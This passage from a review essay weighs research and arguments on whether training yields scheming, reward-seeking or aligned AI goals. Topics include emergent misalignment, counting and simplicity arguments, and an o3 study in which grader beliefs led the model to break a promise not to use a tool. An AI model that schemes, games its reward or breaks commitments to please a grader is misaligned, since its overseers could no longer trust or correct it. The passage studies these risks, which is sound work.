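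In the same work, midtraining was less effective when the model read descriptions of a behaviour but no examples of it. Which text a model has read can also affect simpler kinds of generalization. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a small experiment that continued the pretraining of a 32-billion-weight Olmo model on selected text. One selection steadily pushed the model towards copying surface patterns and another towards the underlying rule, while randomly chosen text left it switching between the two.

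### What a crossover would look like in a language model

None of these results yet shows a crossover like Garcia and Koelling's, although earlier training can in principle make a network selective in that way. An equivalent result would involve two kinds of data and two dispositions, with each kind of data better at teaching a different disposition.

Betley and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with controls trained to comply with harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions but mostly kept refusing harmful requests, and the controls did the reverse. But the controls' data taught compliance directly, so their compliance doesn't show how ready the model was to learn it. For a fair comparison, each kind of data has to teach both dispositions.

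Wang and colleagues found that different datasets led to different kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned wanting control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice, which was close to what their training data contained. Insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice on every kind of misbehaviour that the group scored.

A proper test could use programming help and medical advice as the kinds of data, and secret harm and flattery as the dispositions. That makes four datasets, two of which would contain code that secretly harms the user and code with flattering comments. The researchers would count how many examples a model needs before it shows the disposition on unrelated questions. These invented results would be a crossover:

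| Training data | Examples needed to teach secret harm | Examples needed to teach flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Programming help | 500 | 4,000 |
| Medical advice | 2,000 | 1,000 |

This reversal could not arise just because models learned more from code or found flattery harder to learn.

The answers in the four datasets would need to be similar in length and about equally probable under the original model. The test questions should also be as similar to the programming examples as to the medical ones. Otherwise a model might seem to learn flattery better from medical advice only because the test questions resembled the medical examples.

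Every conditioned rat in Miller and Domjan's experiment received both illness and shock, which suggests a further control for language models. One model could train on harmful code and flattering medical advice, and another on flattering code and harmful medical advice. Both would train on the same amounts of code, medical advice, harm and flattery, so only the pairing would differ. If the pattern in the table is real, the first model should become more harmful and more flattering than the second.

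Parts of such an experiment already exist. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes fine-tuning Olmo and Qwen base models on 66 values, one at a time. Making two versions of the data for each value, one with programming tasks and one with medical questions, would produce the needed grid of values and subject areas.

To test whether pretraining had caused a crossover, researchers would have to change the pretraining text and see whether the pattern reversed. One version might include many stories about programmers who are saboteurs and doctors who are flatterers, and another would swap the professions. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, but their results from adding text late in pretraining suggest that it might be enough to train an existing model further on the stories.

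## Arguments about which goals advanced AI systems would find simplest

Some researchers have tried to predict the goals of future AI systems by asking which goals would be simplest for a neural network to acquire. They mostly consider systems that know they are in training and understand how it works. Such a system could earn a high reward while pursuing almost any goal, so its performance in training would reveal little about its goal.

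*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines at length the goals a model might acquire. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, for example, several goals would lead it to collect them.

| What the model wants | Name for this | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gold coins | intended goal | it wants them |
| Round gold things | proxy goal | coins are round and gold |
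| Reward in the current episode | reward-seeking | coins bring reward |
| As many paperclips as possible, ever | scheming | doing well may help it gain the power to make paperclips later |

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model somewhat more capable than people, if it pursued coherent goals, understood its situation and was trained with the standard methods of the time. He based very little of that estimate on simplicity.

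### The argument from simplicity

The argument that simplicity favours schemers owes much to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Training favours models that implement simple algorithms.
2. Models that perform equally well can share the same knowledge and planning ability, and differ only in their goals.
3. The intended goal, such as acting in accordance with human values, is complex.
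4. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to scheme, so the simplest of these goals is probably simpler than the intended one.
5. Other things being equal, training therefore favours a schemer.

Similar reasoning can favour reward-seeking, since "earn reward" is a single goal that applies to every task. But the third premise depends on what developers want. If they only want gold coins, the intended goal is already simple. Hubinger and his co-authors have suggested that predicting the next piece of text is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which is partly why Hubinger worries less about scheming in pretraining.

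Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but he thinks this matters little on its own. People who use the argument seldom specify what they mean by "simple". They could mean the length of a program that does what the network does, or the number of weights the network uses to do it. Carlsmith mostly uses the second meaning because it suggests why training would favour simplicity. Weights that the goal doesn't need can help earn more reward. He also warns against calling a goal simple merely because it is likely, since that would make the first premise true by definition.

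### Do simple goals fill more of the weight space?

StefanHex and Julian_R (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggest another reason to accept the first premise. They suspect that a simpler goal requires fixing fewer of the network's weights. With three weights, for example, fixing one leaves a surface, which a search is more likely to hit than the line left by fixing two.

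For example, suppose every weight lies between 0 and 1, and "fixing" a weight means keeping it within a range 0.1 wide. A goal that fixes one weight fills 10% of weight space, and a goal that fixes two fills 1%. Each additional fixed weight makes the goal ten times rarer, much as extra complexity makes a function rarer among random weights.

Three games provide examples. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" seems simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end". In the second game, an agent collected apples for points and shields for protection against five monsters, and it kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. "Collect shields and apples" is simpler than a goal that depends on the monsters. The third game rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent chopped trees no matter how many were left,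 but later it chopped them only when more than six remained.

StefanHex and Julian_R compared these goals by intuition, after the agents' behaviour was known. The tree game also shows that a simple goal may not last if a more complicated one leads to more reward. One reader replied that the order in which a network learns things probably matters more than how much space each solution fills.

The pair proposed to train a few hundred networks, disturb their weights slightly, retrain them, and estimate how many directions the weights could move in without changing the goal, but they did not have time to do it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's large sets of maze agents show how often each preference occurs, but not how much of the weight space it fills.

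### Pointing to a concept the model already has

The opposing case starts from what a capable model already knows. Carlsmith credits parts of it to Hubinger and to the researcher Paul Christiano:

1. A model that can scheme must already represent the intended goal and the reward process.
2. To pursue something it already represents, the model only has to connect that representation to its choices.
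3. This connection, or pointer, takes few weights even if the concept is complex.
4. A complex intended goal therefore costs hardly more than a simple one.

His example compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more weights to represent. But if a model has learned both concepts, it isn't clear why pursuing wabi-sabi would take more weights than pursuing pleasure.

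Carlsmith roughly estimates how many weights a trillion-weight model would need to represent a concept and to point to one. If at most 1% of the weights represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. Pointing to a concept would take far fewer weights, because even if the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), a 50-bit label would be enough to distinguish them all. At one weight per bit, a typical pointer would need about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

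Some goals might still take less information to point to than others. Carlsmith imagines that the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list, in which larger numbers take more digits to write. He made up the positions below, and the last column follows from them.

| Goal | Position in the list | Binary digits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some long-term goal | 100 or lower | 7 at most |
| The intended goal | 12,634 | 14 |
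| Reward in the current episode | 35,364 | 16 |

Whether a difference of seven bits matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If simpler goals are favoured because they free weights for other uses, seven weights in a trillion are negligible, as Carlsmith thinks. But if training finds goals in proportion to how common they are among random weights, those seven bits could make the long-term goal 2⁷ = 128 times as common as the intended one. His estimates therefore count against only the first version of the simplicity argument. He mentions the experiments on random networks but had not studied them in depth.

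A schemer also has to work out that performing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act on that goal openly. Carlsmith supposes that a network can take 10,000 sequential steps per input and that a schemer uses ten of them, or 0.1%, for this extra reasoning. A simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the weights, so he guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. He calls this a toy calculation. It compares time with weights, and nobody knows how much reward a model would lose by having slightly less of either. A model with a memory might also need to do some of the reasoning only once.

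Carlsmith has another reason for doubt. If training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, it might produce a model with the goal of maximising hydrogen, even if its training was entirely about gold coins, which he finds implausible. One possible reply is that whatever matters in training becomes simpler for the model to pursue. But that would also make the intended goal and reward simpler, since they matter in training more than almost anything else.

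### The counting argument

A related argument does without simplicity. Carlsmith states it like this:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can earn a high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. In this sense, more of the possible high-reward models are schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

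The second premise assumes that scheming would protect the model's goal. It may not, because training keeps adjusting a model even when it performs well, and this could change the goal.

Carlsmith relies on a looser version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this isn't "especially principled". If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have eaten at a Mexican one because he prefers the food. The count is a useful guide only if we know little about Bob's tastes, which correspond to the inductive bias of training.

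In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ functions fit those examples, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to other sums, yet networks trained this way answer new sums correctly.

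Networks can also fit their training data but do badly on everything else. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fail this way. In one example, these networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although it passed close to many of the bad solutions.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favours one over another. The probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a line drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle.

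| How to draw the line | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and cross it at a right angle | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the line's midpoint | 1/4 |

All three methods are "random", so the question has no answer until someone specifies the method, which for a trained network is the training process.

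### Counting settings instead of functions

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that a sensible count of programs doesn't predict that networks will fail to generalise. More programs implement a simple rule than a complex one, because a simple rule specifies less of the program and the rest can be anything. Counting programs is therefore equivalent to favouring simple ones.

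Suppose, for example, that a network's weights amount to 20 bits. A general rule for addition uses 8 bits, and the other 12 can take any value, so 2¹² = 4,096 settings implement it. A network that memorises needs 12 bits to store the training answers, and the remaining 8 determine its answers to other sums, which gives 2⁸ = 256 settings. These settings can produce 256 different memorising functions, but 94% of the settings that fit the training data implement the single general rule. Belrose and Pope count functions in their parody, whereas the experiments on random networks suggest that it is better to count settings of the weights.

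The same method can be applied to goals, with some strong assumptions. Suppose that pointing to the intended goal fixes k bits of the weights. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, so those bits are free, but its extra reasoning fixes m bits. Then

settings that scheme / settings with the intended goal = 2^(k − m)

If k is 14, schemers are 16 times as common when m is 10 and 1/64 as common when m is 20. Byrnes thinks any very capable system would already be able to deceive and plan far ahead, which would make m small. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning might need its own weights. Nobody has measured k or m, and the formula also assumes that training finds settings in proportion to their number.

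Another participant in that discussion brings up CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few training levels greatly reduced the failures. If agents picked up arbitrary goals that happened to fit, this small change should have helped much less. Byrnes replies that CoinRun agents can't scheme. An agent that only wants to go right gets less reward when the coin is moved, so training on those levels discourages that goal. A schemer would go to the coin in those levels too, whatever it ultimately wanted. This is a good reason not to be much reassured by CoinRun, but it also means that experiments on simple agents can't support the counting argument.

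*Counting arguments in AI safety* accepts that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works. Perhaps very few of the sets of DNA that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but mice have legs because selection favoured them. Similarly, we need to know what training selects for before we can say how rare a safe goal would be.

### Whether there is a goal to count

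Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model has a "goal slot" whose contents could change while everything else stayed the same. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and a goal is our summary of the resulting behaviour. They argue that separating goals from abilities would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might serve another. If so, there is no separate set of goals to count, and the behaviour in the training data is a better guide to what a model will do.

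The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied offers some evidence for both sides. It behaved more like a mixture of habits than a system with one fixed goal, but changing a single activation could redirect it, which is a crude version of replacing the goal in a slot.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They reject the counting argument for scheming and also argue that inductive bias works against it. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it is safe to do so. However, only the schemer's actions change, while its goal stays the same. The argument therefore depends on whether sensitivity or description length is the better measure of simplicity. Networks trained on parity eventually learned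 a function that is short to describe but as sensitive as possible to changes in its input.

### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, combines reward and inductive bias. It treats an AI model's motivations as patterns in the network that gain or lose influence during training. A motivation gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training strengthens. The theory therefore predicts that motivations will be common if they lead to such behaviour and the network acquires them easily.

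Three groups of motivations can earn about as much reward as possible. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it such as being deployed. Schemers want something they could later use their influence to get. The third group combines narrower motivations, such as passing tests in programming tasks and pleasing the reader in essays, that together earn the maximum. The intended goal may earn slightly less than all three, because graders sometimes mistakenly reward what developers don't want.

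Which of these groups training favors then depends on inductive bias, and simplicity is only one part of that bias. A single general goal may take fewer weights to represent than a large mixture of goals. But a model can act faster from a narrow habit than from a general goal, because it doesn't have to work out what the goal requires.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from January 2026, adds that training may strengthen general goals in more situations. Suppose a model trains on 100 equally common kinds of task. A habit useful in one kind is relevant to 1% of the training, while a general goal could be relevant to all of it. This advantage disappears if what the model learns about pursuing reward in one kind of task doesn't carry over to the others.

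Redwood Research also argues that fitness-seekers have an advantage over schemers. A schemer needs some way to stop pursuing reward when that no longer serves its long-term goal. Training never uses the part of the network that would do this, so that part might degrade and leave a model that only pursues reward.

Reward is only one of several things a fitness-seeker might want. One that wants reward might care about the reward for the whole episode or only the reward that follows its current action. When a single reward comes at the end, as is common for language models, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so training does not distinguish them. Other goals would lead to different behaviour in an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in a sealed environment. A model that wanted reward now would accept, while one that wanted to be deployed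 would decline because accepting might prevent its deployment.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* claims that the misbehaviour of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, although it is still somewhat incoherent. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) directly tested part of this claim on successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as how much a model's beliefs about what its grader prefers change its behaviour.

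The researchers made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the second copy read the opposite. They then counted how often each copy used the first style:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the leadership prefers it

For example, rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. Comparing two authorities matters because a model might use one style more often just from having read a lot about it.

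The gap tended to grow over the course of training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. The model's beliefs about the grader also came to affect its honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. What the model thought the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

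Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit faulty rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in a second such model, but that model had also developed a weaker tendency to exploit rewards.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a large language model more reward-seeking, but not that simplicity is the reason, because following the grader may have earned more reward than doing what the developers intended. A better test of simplicity would use tasks in which both behaviors always earn the same reward. The measure also can't distinguish reward-seekers from schemers, since both would do what they think the grader will reward.

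### How the premises fare against experiments

The evidence for the individual premises is very uneven.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Networks favour simple functions | measured directly in small networks, and varies with their design |
| Agents favour simple goals | toy games, with complexity judged by intuition |
| A concept the model already represents is cheap to turn into a goal | indirect, from fine-tuning that changes dispositions |
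| Complex concepts cost no more to point to than simple ones | no measurement |
| Most settings that earn a high reward are schemers | no measurement |
| Reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking | measured in one training run of a large model |
| Reasoning that training never uses wastes away | no direct measurement |

Any ranking of goals by simplicity would hold only for a particular kind of network with a particular pretraining history, because what counts as simple depends on both.

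Evidence from pretrained models gives some support to the claim that agents more easily acquire goals involving concepts they already represent. Experiments on emergent misalignment found that very small changes were enough to make a model harmful. However, these experiments changed the model's dispositions and did not compare how easily a model can be trained to pursue simple and complex concepts. Researchers could make that comparison by choosing concepts that a model represents equally well but that differ in complexity, and counting how many examples it takes to make the model pursue each one.

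Hermann and colleagues' distinction between availability and predictivity may also apply to goals. A concept that a network uses throughout training may be highly available even if it is complex, which would favour the intended goal and reward over hydrogen. A goal's predictivity would be how reliably it earns reward. If graders make mistakes, reward-seeking earns reward more reliably than the intended goal, so more training could eventually favour it even if it was harder to learn at first.

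Brown and Young's maze experiments fit poorly with the idea that a schemer's unused reasoning would gradually disappear. Their agents kept early preferences that no longer brought reward but barely reduced it. A schemer's long-term goal could persist in the same way if it almost never affected what the model did in training. But unlike the agents' preferences, which had once been rewarded, a schemer's plan to abandon reward would never have been rewarded.
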